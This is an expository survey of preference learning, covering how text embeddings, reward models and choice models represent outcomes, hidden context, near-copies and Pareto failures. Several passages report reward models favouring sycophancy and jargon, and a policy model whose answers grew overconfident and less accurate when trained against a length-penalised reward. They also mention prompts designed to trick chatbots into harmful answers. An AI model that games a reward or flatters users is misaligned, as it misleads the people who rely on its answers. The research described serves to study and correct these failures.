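Text embeddings often place two statements close together even though the same person would value them very differently, because developers train these embeddings mainly to match texts by topic and meaning. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) studies this problem on online platforms where people write political statements and vote on each other's.

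One example statement begins "It should be legal. Religion has no place in politics". Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" reverses the opinion, but a standard embedding gives the two versions a similarity of 0.87. A paraphrase that keeps the original opinion gets only 0.82. A system that relied on these similarities would predict that the writer prefers the opposite opinion to a paraphrase of their own.

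### Stance and wording

The similarity here is cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. Blair and colleagues assume that a few directions in the embedding carry a text's stance, and that all the directions at right angles to them carry topic, style and wording. The similarity of two texts a and x then splits into two parts:

a·x = (stance of a)·(stance of x) + (wording of a)·(wording of x)

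Suppose a statement's stance makes up 16% of its vector's squared length and its wording the other 84%. The reversed statement has the opposite stance and the same wording, so its cosine similarity to the original is −0.16 + 0.84 = 0.68. A paraphrase with the same stance and completely different wording gets 0.16 + 0 = 0.16. If we multiply the wording part by a weight λ, which is 1 in cosine similarity, the two scores become 0.84λ − 0.16 and 0.16, so the paraphrase scores higher only when λ is below 0.38.

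This flaw is easy to miss in ordinary data because people who share an opinion often share vocabulary. The part of the encoding that captures wording can therefore help predict votes, even though people don't vote based on wording.

### Ordinary statements and adversarial ones

The study uses 11 data sets from online deliberations and surveys, with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. Each test item is a triplet: a participant's own text, a statement they rated higher and a statement they rated lower. An embedding gets the triplet right if it represents the participant's text as more similar to the higher-rated statement. Blair and colleagues average over data sets, which matters because one data set supplies 93% of the triplets and four have fewer than 20 participants.

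GPT-4o then rewrote participants' texts to make 875 hard triplets. In each triplet, one statement expresses the participant's opinion in new words, and the other reverses the opinion but keeps the words. The table shows the percentage of triplets that each of four embeddings got right, before and after the retraining described below.

| Embedding | Natural | Hard | Natural, retrained | Hard, retrained |
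|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 | 68.6 | 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 | 63.0 | 78.7 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2 | 6.3 | 61.1 | 32.8 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 | 8.2 | 58.6 | 27.4 |

Before retraining, three of the four embeddings scored well below the 50% expected from guessing on the hard triplets. Blair and colleagues take the drop to suggest that the success of cosine similarity on natural data comes almost entirely from wording. The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the rewrites make the difference in wording as large as possible, so wording can outweigh even a useful stance part. The invented embedding above would get every such triplet wrong, but its stance part would still help with ordinary pairs whose wording differs less.

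To retrain the embedding, Blair and colleagues generated opinions on 2,000 political and social issues and turned them into hard triplets in the same way, without using any evaluation data. They fitted it with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the difference between two cosine similarities as the difference in utility. For sentence-T5-XL, 750 triplets were enough.

They also prove that this kind of data pushes training in the right direction. If wording favours the wrong statement on average once stance is held fixed, any λ that is at least 0 and below 1 gives a lower expected loss than λ = 1. However, the best λ on such triplets is below 0, because shared wording there is evidence of disagreement. They therefore stop training early, before the embedding learns to treat similar wording as a sign of disagreement.

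Much of the gain comes from training on triplets in which stance and wording conflict. Sentence-T5-XL scored 80.0% on the hard triplets after that training, but only 59.3% when retrained on triplets in which shared opinions came with shared words. The gains on natural data were small for every embedding. With sentence-T5-XL, accuracy rose for 52% of the test participants and fell for 31%. GPT-4o classified a sample of the remaining errors and attributed 61% of them to surface similarity. It attributed another 20% to participants writing too little to reveal their views, which no change to the embedding can fix.

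### A projection learned from votes

If people have already voted on a topic, their votes can show which directions in the encoding matter. Blair and colleagues leave sentence-T5-XL unchanged and, for each data set, learn a separate linear map from its vectors to 20 coordinates. This gives an ideal-point model in which each participant's point is the mapped vector of their own text. In the religion example, the original statement's similarity after mapping is −0.74 to the reversed statement and 0.99 to the paraphrase.

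They then dropped the model's assumptions one at a time.

| Model on the frozen embedding | Natural (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map, distance | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Neural network instead of a linear map | 73.5 | 66.5 |
| Separate maps for participants and statements | 77.0 | 73.7 |
| Inner product instead of distance | 77.9 | 73.3 |

The neural network did worse on both tests, probably because it overfitted. The other two changes made almost no difference on natural data but lowered the score on the hard triplets by more than seven points. A developer who looked only at natural votes would have had no reason to choose the first model over the last.

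A linear map can't add information about a statement, so the frozen embedding must already have contained the information about people's preferences. Cosine similarity failed to isolate it because it weights every direction equally. Poor predictions from cosine similarity are therefore weak evidence that an embedding is unsuitable for learning utilities. The embedding may only need its directions reweighted, and about 50 triplets per topic were enough for the linear map to outperform the retrained embedding.

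The 77.6% figure overstates how well the map handles new statements. Blair and colleagues divided the data by participant, so the test participants voted on many of the same statements as the training participants. One abortion survey has only five statements, and the training votes show which of them are popular. The hard triplets are better evidence here because the map was not trained on their rewritten statements, although a language model wrote them.

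### Similarities that match human judgement

We could also ask people which outcomes are alike, as Bobu and colleagues did with robot movements. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) test whether a model learns human values more easily when the similarities it uses are closer to people's. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or taking a break from remote work. About 20 people rated the similarity of each of the 1,225 pairs. Other people rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, fairness, loyalty and enjoyability.

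Twenty language models supplied similarities for the same pairs, and each model's similarities served as the kernel for a simple learner. In each of 1,000 rounds, the learner chose among ten actions, all drawn from the same 25 of the 50, and received a noisy version of the average human rating for its choice. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

For nine of the ten scales, learners with more human-like similarities chose better among the unseen actions. The rank correlation ranged from 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.63 for morality. Each correlation is across only 20 sets of similarities, so the study's very small p-values must come from counting repeated runs as separate observations.

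The exception was difficulty, with a correlation of −0.24. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities. Another possibility is that people ignore difficulty when they judge similarity, so an easy act of kindness and a hard one seem alike. The moral scales would then have an advantage, since stealing a quarter and refusing to pay a taxi driver may seem similar because both are dishonest. If so, people's similarity judgments already contain part of what the learner is supposed to find out.

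Performance on unseen actions correlated most strongly with how well the similarities between practised and unseen actions agreed with human judgement. For morality, this correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.50 for the similarities among practised actions. This fits the Gaussian-process formula given earlier, which multiplies everything learned from the old outcomes by k*, their similarities to the new outcome.

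A control experiment used similarities based only on the number of characters in each description. With these, the learner's choices among unseen actions had an average morality rating of 52, compared with 71 when it used the human similarities. When the reward was the length of the description, the length-based similarities did better than the human ones in the first phase, 80 to 70, but slightly worse on unseen actions, 44 to 48. Wynn and colleagues found that this last result depended heavily on how the actions were split in half. So even similarities made for the task can predict badly from 25 examples.

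### Features that accompany approval

Wording made similarity in the text embeddings misleading even before any training on votes. Training on comparisons can create a similar error when a feature that people don't value happens to accompany one that they do.

Suppose an embedding of answers has one feature for correctness and one for length, and in every training pair the preferred answer is both correct and longer, with x_winner − x_loser = (1, 2). Every training step adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the weights, so weights that start at 0 always give length twice the weight of correctness. For a short correct answer and a long wrong one, the difference between the vectors is (1, −2), so the difference in utility is proportional to 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −3. The model assigns the wrong answer higher utility, and training on more data of the same kind increases the predicted probability that the wrong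 answer is preferred. A one-hot table avoids this mistake because it has no length coordinate, but it also can't score the new answers.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models for such errors. A language model rewrote answers to increase one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness) while changing the rest as little as possible. For each feature, people compared 100 original answers with their rewritten versions.

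The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of these pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The tendency in the training data was often slight. For example, when only one of two training answers contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time.

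List formatting shows why such a test needs human judgements. A preference for lists is an error only where the people in question don't share it. The reward models strongly favoured lists, but people liked them too, and the two sets of preferences differed on only about 15% of pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the models by adding training pairs in which they had rewritten the rejected answer to contain more of the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreeing with the user. The new pairs teach a model that the feature is bad rather than irrelevant. Blair and colleagues stopped training early to avoid the same overcorrection. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the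 original bias or the correction.

### Judgements that depended on something unrecorded

An encoding can also leave out something that affected people's answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. It may be who gave the answer, what they were told to look for, or the weather on the evening someone chose stew.

Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. The company asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families, but a user's income isn't an input to the reward model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant instead of something else, while the other 20% gain 10. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But only 20% of comparisons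 favour reading about the grant, so its fitted utility is log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.4 relative to the alternative. The fit would be the same if the low-income students gained 1,000.

With more than two outcomes, the fit follows a voting rule called the Borda count. The Borda count of an outcome is its average probability of winning against the others:

BC(a) = average over b of P(a over b)

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry utilities rank outcomes by Borda count, given unlimited data in which every pair is equally common and a utility function that can assign any value to any outcome. A one-hot table is such a function, so giving every outcome its own coordinate does not protect against hidden context. The three dinners, compared 100 times per pair, were also ranked by Borda count.

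The Borda order still matches the order of average utilities if hidden context adds independent variation with the same distribution to every outcome, except for some unusual distributions. Ordinary noise in someone's judgements may meet this condition, but the grant does not, because its value varies far more between users than the value of other pages. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, however many there are. The Borda order can differ from the order of average utilities even if a majority favours the outcome with the higher average in every pair.

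We can also describe the Borda count as an average of percentiles. For each user, we find the share of outcomes that a given outcome beats, then average these shares over users. A user's most extreme likes and dislikes therefore count for less than they would in an average of utilities. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences can be dangerous. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences.

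Their proposed remedy begins with detection. Instead of a single utility, the model learns a mean and a variance for each outcome, and the variance represents how much the outcome's utility depends on what the encoding leaves out. The share of variation that the recorded features explain is then

r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average variance)

One test of this used HH-RLHF, a data set in which annotators judged half the pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half, and 0.53 for the two combined when the model's input didn't include which instruction the annotator had followed. A person's inconsistency also lowers r², so a low value doesn't prove that a feature is missing, but a drop after merging two data sets is stronger evidence of it.

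The variances can also make a reward model more cautious. In a test with prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Another version, which learned a distribution of utilities for each answer, did so 32% of the time when it used the mean. Scoring each answer by the lowest 1% of its distribution cut this to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

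### Features that matter only in some contexts

Recording the context doesn't help if the utility function can't use it. Suppose a robot's embedding contains both its distance from a stove and the stove's heat. A linear utility on these two features gives the same value to an extra step away from the stove whether the stove is on or off.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, replace each feature with a calibrated one that depends on the rest of the state. For example, if distance d and heat h both run from 0 to 1, the calibrated distance could be

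d′ = 1 − h(1 − d)

When the stove is off, d′ is 1 everywhere, so distance has no effect on the utility. At full heat, d′ equals d. The formula contains the product of h and d, so the two features interact, like health attributes, but a small neural network learns the shape of the interaction instead of a person specifying it. The utility stays linear in the calibrated features, with one weight for each. For someone who cares more about speed than safety, the robot needs new weights but doesn't have to relearn that cold stoves are harmless.

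To train a calibrated feature, the robot shows a person two states and asks in which state it better respects that feature, such as keeping away from the stove. The person can also answer that the two are equal, which teaches the robot that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off. Ordinary comparisons then determine the weights.

In simulations with a robot arm, the method was up to 15% more accurate than the best alternative after 5 to 10 ordinary comparisons. The alternatives had to learn the effects of context from general preferences. The advantage was largest when only one feature depended on context and that feature was specified for the method, and smaller when all three features depended on context. The simulated people also had linear utilities on calibrated features, as the method assumes.

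Twelve real people then taught a robot how far to keep a utensil from a person and from a stove. They rated the calibrated features as closer to what they wanted than the original ones, with little improvement after 50 questions. Six of them wanted roughly the same behaviour around people, and the other six wanted five different variations, so one set of calibrated features wouldn't suit everyone.

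Forsey-Smerek and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs base features that people can understand. In the simulations, it also sometimes failed to learn that a feature was irrelevant, for example when the stove was off, because randomly chosen questions rarely covered such cases. The state also has to include the relevant context. If the robot has no measure of the stove's heat, it can't learn when distance matters, however many questions it asks.

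### Tests that reveal these errors

Developers commonly test a utility function on a random tenth of the comparisons, held out from training. A one-hot table can also do well on this test, so a good score is weak evidence that outcomes with similar embeddings have similar utilities.

Holding out whole outcomes is a better test. Suppose we have 20,000 random comparisons among 1,000 outcomes, and we set aside 100 outcomes along with every comparison that includes one of them. About 16,200 comparisons remain for training. Of the comparisons set aside, about 3,600 pair a held-out outcome with one that wasn't held out, and about 200 pair two held-out outcomes.

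Test pairs with one new outcome need a separate score from pairs with two. A table can beat 50% on the mixed pairs by treating every new outcome as average and predicting that it loses to a familiar outcome with high utility. On pairs of two new outcomes, a table can do no better than chance, so any accuracy above 50% comes from the features. Holding out near-duplicates together is also important, because a paraphrase of a training statement is hardly a new outcome. Wynn and colleagues' division into 25 practised and 25 unseen actions is a test of this kind, as are the health studies that left out one state at a time.

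Testing on held-out outcomes doesn't reveal a misleading feature if the feature also accompanies approval in the test data. Detecting it requires pairs in which the feature and the value disagree, like Blair and colleagues' hard triplets. Studies of reward models rely on similar tests. *SteerRM* (2026), for example, notes that many reward models score close to chance on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style.

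Developers can also plant a misleading feature. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) adds a sycophantic opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a training set. As a result, when only one answer in a pair has the phrase, that answer is the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test set, the phrase appears in 30% of preferred answers and 30% of rejected ones, so a model that relies on it loses accuracy.

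Such tests require someone to suspect the right feature. *UNMASK* (2026) automates part of the search by looking for surface features that predict which answer people preferred. On RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences, it found mostly length and formatting, without being told to look for them. In one of the six subsets, none of 95 candidate features was significant. That subset may have no misleading surface features, or it may have some that the search can't describe.

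Repeating questions can reveal features that the encoding omits. If someone reliably prefers one of two outcomes that have the same vector, the encoding lacks something that matters to them. If their answer to the same question changes with the time of day or the instructions, the missing information is about the context. Testing on held-out outcomes won't reveal this missing context if the training and test answers came from the same mixture of contexts.

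Correcting one misleading feature can also shift the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to maximise a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty did not increase expressed confidence or reduce accuracy.

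Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from such a substitution, even if the true value of every answer is known. The difference appears only in the answers a model produces after training on the corrected reward. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none that came with the evidence needed to rule out a substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two models, or to pick the best of several answers from each, and then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers.

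## How finely should outcomes be told apart?

Someone has to decide what counts as a single outcome before an encoding can place outcomes near each other or far apart. A one-hot table needs a list of outcomes, which could have one entry for "dinner at home" or separate entries for dinner at home alone, with friends and after a quarrel. In an embedding, the features determine which outcomes are distinct, because two outcomes with the same vector always get the same utility.

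### When are two outcomes the same?

Philosophers came to this question through apparent counterexamples to the rule that rational preferences are transitive. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. This is a preference cycle, so no utility function on the three outcomes can reproduce it. But Maurice has an explanation. If he stayed home when he could have gone mountaineering, he would look like a coward, and turning down Rome carries no such shame. For him, staying home is therefore two outcomes, and his full ranking has no cycle:

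1. staying home when the alternative was Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying home when the alternative was mountaineering

This repair is too permissive. Maurice's three comparisons originally formed a triangle in the comparison graph, and two of the eight possible sets of answers were cycles. After the redescription, the comparisons form a path through four outcomes. A path has no cycles, so all eight sets of answers fit some utility function. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. If any difference between two situations can split an outcome in two, transitivity doesn't rule out any choices.

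The problem also affects prediction. Suppose we label every option with the alternative it was compared with. A list of n options then becomes n(n − 1) outcomes, each of which appears in only one pair. The comparison graph splits into separate pairs, so no answer is evidence about any other, and the representation is equivalent to the table of pairs from earlier sections.

Broome made the argument in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), and suggested two remedies. The first counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, so an encoding would give both versions of staying home the same vector. The second allows any number of outcomes but requires a person to be indifferent between two of them when nothing justifies a preference, so an encoding would give the two versions different vectors and force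 their utilities to be equal. The similarity penalty that Fageot and colleagues add to their loss is a soft version of the second remedy, because it discourages differences in utility between similar outcomes without forbidding such differences.

Both remedies require judging which preferences are reasonable, which is awkward for a system meant to learn what a person values. Broome argues that moderate Humeans cannot use either remedy, because they hold that rationality requires preferences to be consistent but that no preference is irrational on its own. The philosopher James Dreier replied that Maurice's other preferences can show whether staying home is one outcome or two. Maurice has two outcomes in mind if he cares about how staying home relates to the option he turned down, but he has made a mistake if he just hadn't noticed the cycle.

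Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer staying home, when the alternative was Rome, to mountaineering. Mamou objects that the test can give the wrong verdict. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but her reason is that going to Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. Her choices seem as reasonable as his, yet nothing in her story implies that she would pass the test. A learning system would also struggle to apply the test, because it could only ask Maurice about the choice hypothetically. Nobody can actually offer him the choice, since if mountaineering is on offer, Rome isn't the alternative to staying home.

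In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) criticise redescriptions that save an axiom only by making it trivial. In one of their examples, from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest takes the middle piece of cake from a plate of three, but takes the smallest piece when the plate holds only the two smaller ones. No fixed ranking of the pieces explains both choices. If we redescribe each outcome as the piece the guest takes and the pieces left for others, the conflict disappears, but only because the two plates no longer share any outcomes.

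They ask for redescriptions that someone has developed into a proper theory. When they redescribe the Allais gambles from the first section using theories of regret and disappointment, the result either keeps the independence axiom or reproduces the choices Allais described, but not both.

A natural test of a redescription for a learned utility is whether it predicts new choices. Suppose the three pieces of cake have sizes 1, 2 and 3, and the guest's utility is the size of the piece, minus 1.5 if it is the largest on the plate. This explains both recorded choices. It also predicts that the guest will take the piece of size 2 from a plate with only sizes 2 and 3 (a utility of 2 against 1.5), and the piece of size 3 from a plate with sizes 1 to 4 (3 against 2.5). A separate coordinate for each combination of piece and plate would fit the recorded choices equally well, but it couldn't predict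 either of these new choices.

Sen's other example is harder to encode. Someone accepts an invitation to tea, but stays away if the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the added option changes what they believe about the host. A feature for "cocaine was on offer" would fit this case, but the guest might react the same way to many other discoveries about the host, and the list of options doesn't show what those discoveries have in common.

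### Red buses and blue buses

We can also go wrong by treating two outcomes as fully distinct when they barely differ. Suppose a commuter chooses between a car and a red bus and likes them equally. McFadden's formula from the previous sections, also known as Luce's rule, gives each a probability of 1/2. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. The commuter doesn't care about colour, so all three options have the same utility, and the rule now gives each a probability of 1/3. But repainting buses shouldn't make the commuter less likely to drive, so a sensible prediction would be 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each colour of bus.

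Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, state the assumption that causes this. Each option's utility has its own random error, drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, and the person picks the option with the highest total. The red and blue buses therefore get two separate chances of a large positive error, although in reality anything that makes the red bus attractive on a given morning makes the blue one attractive too.

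An embedding doesn't solve this problem by itself. If both buses have the same vector, they get the same utility, but Luce's rule still counts them as two options. The similarity has to affect the errors as well as the utilities.

The nested logit model does this by putting similar options into groups, called nests. For a car and a nest of buses, the probability of driving is

P(car) = exp(u(car)) / (exp(u(car)) + (sum over buses of exp(u(bus)/λ))^λ)

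where λ is between 0 and 1. The errors of two options in the same nest have a correlation of 1 − λ². When all the utilities are 0, the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + 2^λ).

| λ | Correlation between the buses' errors | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 41% | 29% |
| Close to 0 | Close to 1 | 50% | 25% |

The modeller has to choose the nests, and options can resemble each other in several ways. A night bus is the same kind of vehicle as a day bus and runs at the same hours as a night train, but in the basic model it can belong to only one nest.

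A model with normally distributed errors doesn't need nests, because any kernel can be used to set the correlations between errors. If the two buses' errors have a correlation of 0.8 and the car's error is independent of both, the car's share is 43%. An embedding also produces such correlations if the person's weights vary from one occasion to the next, since outcomes with similar vectors then gain and lose utility together. But calculating choice probabilities among many options usually requires simulation instead of a simple formula.

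The jump from 1/2 to 1/3 can't appear when people compare only two options at a time, but assuming independent errors can still distort the utilities. Suppose a person compares an answer with a copy that corrects one typo. The correction is worth 0.1, and each answer's error has a variance of 1. If the errors were independent, the person would choose the corrected copy 53% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.99 because the two answers are nearly identical, the person would choose it 76% of the time. From that comparison alone, a Bradley-Terry model would infer a utility gap of 1.15, instead of the 0.11 it would infer if the errors were independent, making the typo seem ten times as important as it is.

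### Copies in a comparison data set

If one person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, copying an outcome does no harm, because the same utilities fit the old and new comparisons. But Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when people disagree, a one-hot table ranks outcomes by Borda count, the average rate at which each outcome beats the others. A copy adds another opponent to that average, which can change the ranking.

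Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an example with three groups of people. The first group, 40% of the total, ranks the outcomes a, b, c from best to worst. Another 30% rank them c, a, b, and the remaining 30% b, c, a. Within each group, people choose an outcome over the next one down about ten times out of eleven. When we pool everyone's choices, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. The pooled preferences form a cycle even though each group has a consistent ranking.

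The table adds up each outcome's win rates, counting 0.5 for an outcome against itself or its copy.

| Outcome | Three outcomes | After copying c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Copying c changes nobody's preferences, but it moves b into first place because b usually beats c and a usually loses to c. When utilities are fitted without a penalty on their size, a goes from 0.12 ahead of b to 0.10 behind.

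A developer can easily handle exact copies by merging their data. Near-copies, such as two answers that differ by a synonym, are more common and harder to handle. Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a sufficiently close copy changes every fitted utility by an arbitrarily small amount and gives the copy nearly the same utility as the original. They prove that the standard regularised fit isn't robust in this sense.

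Their alternative multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both outcomes. An outcome's weight is the share of the embedding space that lies closer to it than to any other outcome in the data. For example, in a unit square with outcomes at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of the third outcome at (0.9, 1), the weights of the first two fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third outcome's weight drops to 0.025 and its near-copy gets 0.395, so together they have 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 the third outcome had alone.

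Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted fit is robust if each person's utility changes gradually across the embedding and the data contain the true win rate for every pair. They also show that it approximates the standard fit to every possible outcome, spread evenly through the space. But even spacing is a convention, and it gives a region of strange answers that nobody would write as much weight as an equally large region of ordinary ones.

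The method also relies on distances in the embedding. In the religion example from the previous section, a statement and its reversal had a similarity of 0.87, so the method could treat them as near-copies and make them share weight. One-hot vectors are all equally far apart, so with them the method can't recognize copies and gives every outcome the same weight.

To test the method on text, Procaccia and colleagues generated descriptions of Paris with GPT-4o-mini. They used the same model to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average score in the original data, but art overtook it when the data included extra near-copies. The weighted fit gave nearly the same scores on both data sets. Procaccia and colleagues built this case to show the problem, and they acknowledge that it doesn't measure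 how often near-copies cause it in practice.

The weight can be divided in other ways, but the obvious requirements can conflict. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025), which is about redundant tests in benchmarks, proves that one natural form of continuity is incompatible with two of its other conditions when the data contain perfect copies. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) points out that an outcome may share less weight with a close neighbour than with a distant one if the close neighbour has copies of its own.

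### A better near-copy with a lower score

Near-copies can also expose a failure specific to embeddings. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, study reward models trained on written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They treat each principle as a voter who compares answers along one direction in the embedding. A reasonable minimum requirement, called Pareto optimality, is that if every voter prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get the higher score.

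In a small version of their construction, each pair of answers comes up equally often, and the helpfulness voter makes two thirds of the judgements.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | −1 |
| R | 2 | −1.5 |
| P′ | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If we fit a linear utility to P, Q and R alone, the weights are 0.47 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. These weights correctly rank P′ above P. If we add P′ to the data and refit, the weights become 0.21 and −0.31, and P′ now scores lower than P, although it is better on both principles.

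The near-copy causes this by doubling the number of comparisons against P. The best fit now puts Q further above P and R closer to Q. With two weights, the model can do this only by making harmlessness count against an answer. The direct comparison between P′ and P hardly matters, because their vectors are so close that getting the order wrong adds only about 0.0001 to its loss.

A one-hot table would avoid this mistake if every voter had judged every pair, because P′ would win at least as often as P against each other answer. Clone-robust weights also fix this example, since P and P′ would share the weight that P had alone. But they don't always work. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) first showed that a linear reward model can violate Pareto optimality, using three answers that each had a near-copy. Dividing the weight equally within each pair of copies doesn't remove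 that violation.

A more flexible utility doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality either. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can occur with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with networks that have one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded weights. Their proofs add enough answers that the extra flexibility can't prevent the failure. Four answers are enough for a linear utility, and the same construction uses 112 for a polynomial of degree ten.

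They also prove that for linear utilities, under suitable assumptions, the fit satisfies Pareto optimality even for pairs that nobody compared if the differences between compared answers have equal lengths and point evenly in all directions. The fit can still contradict a consistent majority ranking. Real data are far from this ideal, and near-copies always produce very short differences. But the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing or reweighting comparisons, without changing the loss.

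### Can a richer encoding fit worse?

Dong and colleagues argue that distinguishing more outcomes can make a reward model worse. They start from the excess loss, which is how much higher the model's average loss is than the loss of a predictor that knows the true pooled probability p for every pair. They split it into two parts:

excess loss = average of D(p, q) + average of D(q, σ(u(x) − u(y)))

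D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting the second probability when the first is correct. The quantity q is the average of p over all pairs with the same encoding. The first term, the embedding loss, measures the information lost by giving different outcomes the same vector. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly a single utility function fits the averaged probabilities.

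Their example has three responses with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). People prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each with probability 2/3.

Suppose the encoding keeps only the first feature. The first and third responses then have the same vector. One of them beats the second response 2/3 of the time and the other 1/3 of the time, so q is 1/2. It is also 1/2 between the first and third. With both features, every response has its own vector and q equals p, but the best-fitting utilities for a symmetric cycle are equal, so the model again predicts 1/2 for every pair. In both cases, the loss per distinct pair is

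D(2/3, 1/2) = (2/3) log(4/3) + (1/3) log(2/3) ≈ 0.057

measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Encoding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The second feature moves the loss from one column to the other without changing the total.

A richer encoding can never raise the lowest achievable loss if the encodings are nested, meaning that we can always compute the coarse vector from the fine one, and the scoring layer can represent any function of the vector. A model with the fine encoding can then discard the extra detail and reproduce any utility available with the coarse one. The lowest agreement cost may rise, but never by more than the embedding loss falls.

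Dong and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they prove a lower bound on the excess loss and study how that bound changes as the encoding gets richer. One part of the bound falls, while the other part, which depends on cycles, is at least as large as a quantity that rises. But a rising lower bound doesn't show that the loss itself rises, because the bound may just be getting closer to the true value.

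Their theorem also restricts the utilities. The predicted probability for each pair must be no further from 1/2 than q is. This condition can be severe, though they describe it as mild. Suppose people choose a over b half the time and b over c half the time, but a over c nine times in ten. With a separate vector for each outcome, the restriction forces a, b and c to have equal utility, so the model must predict 50% for a over c. If a and b share a vector, q is 0.7 for either of them against c, and the model is allowed to predict that.

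| Encoding | Utilities allowed | Excess loss per pair |
|---|---|---|
| a and b share a vector | Restricted or any | 0.068 |
| Separate vectors | Restricted | 0.123 |
| Separate vectors | Any | 0.049 |

The richer encoding is worse only because of the restriction. Without it, separate vectors give the lowest loss of the three.

The experimental results need another explanation, because Dong and colleagues fitted scores without this restriction. They used people's ratings of jokes (the Jester data set), rankings of types of sushi, and human judgements of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. They embedded the items with pretrained sentence encoders, grouped items that had the same vector at a given dimension, and fitted one score per group. As the dimension grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose on all three data sets. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

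This minimum couldn't occur if the encodings were nested and the scores fully fitted, so incomplete fitting is one possible cause. Dong and colleagues used gradient descent with a step size that started at 0.05 and then decreased. If their loss is an average over all pairs, the gradient for each score shrinks as the number of groups grows. With m equal groups and a constant step size of 0.05, removing most of the initial error takes about 40m steps, or 80 steps for two groups and 4,000 for a hundred. A fixed number of steps could therefore be enough for the coarse encodings but not for the fine ones.

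The encodings for the real data may also not have been nested. Dong and colleagues say that the binary codes in their synthetic test were nested by construction, but they don't say this about the other data sets. Without nesting, adding a dimension could merge some outcomes while separating others, so the lowest achievable loss could go up or down.

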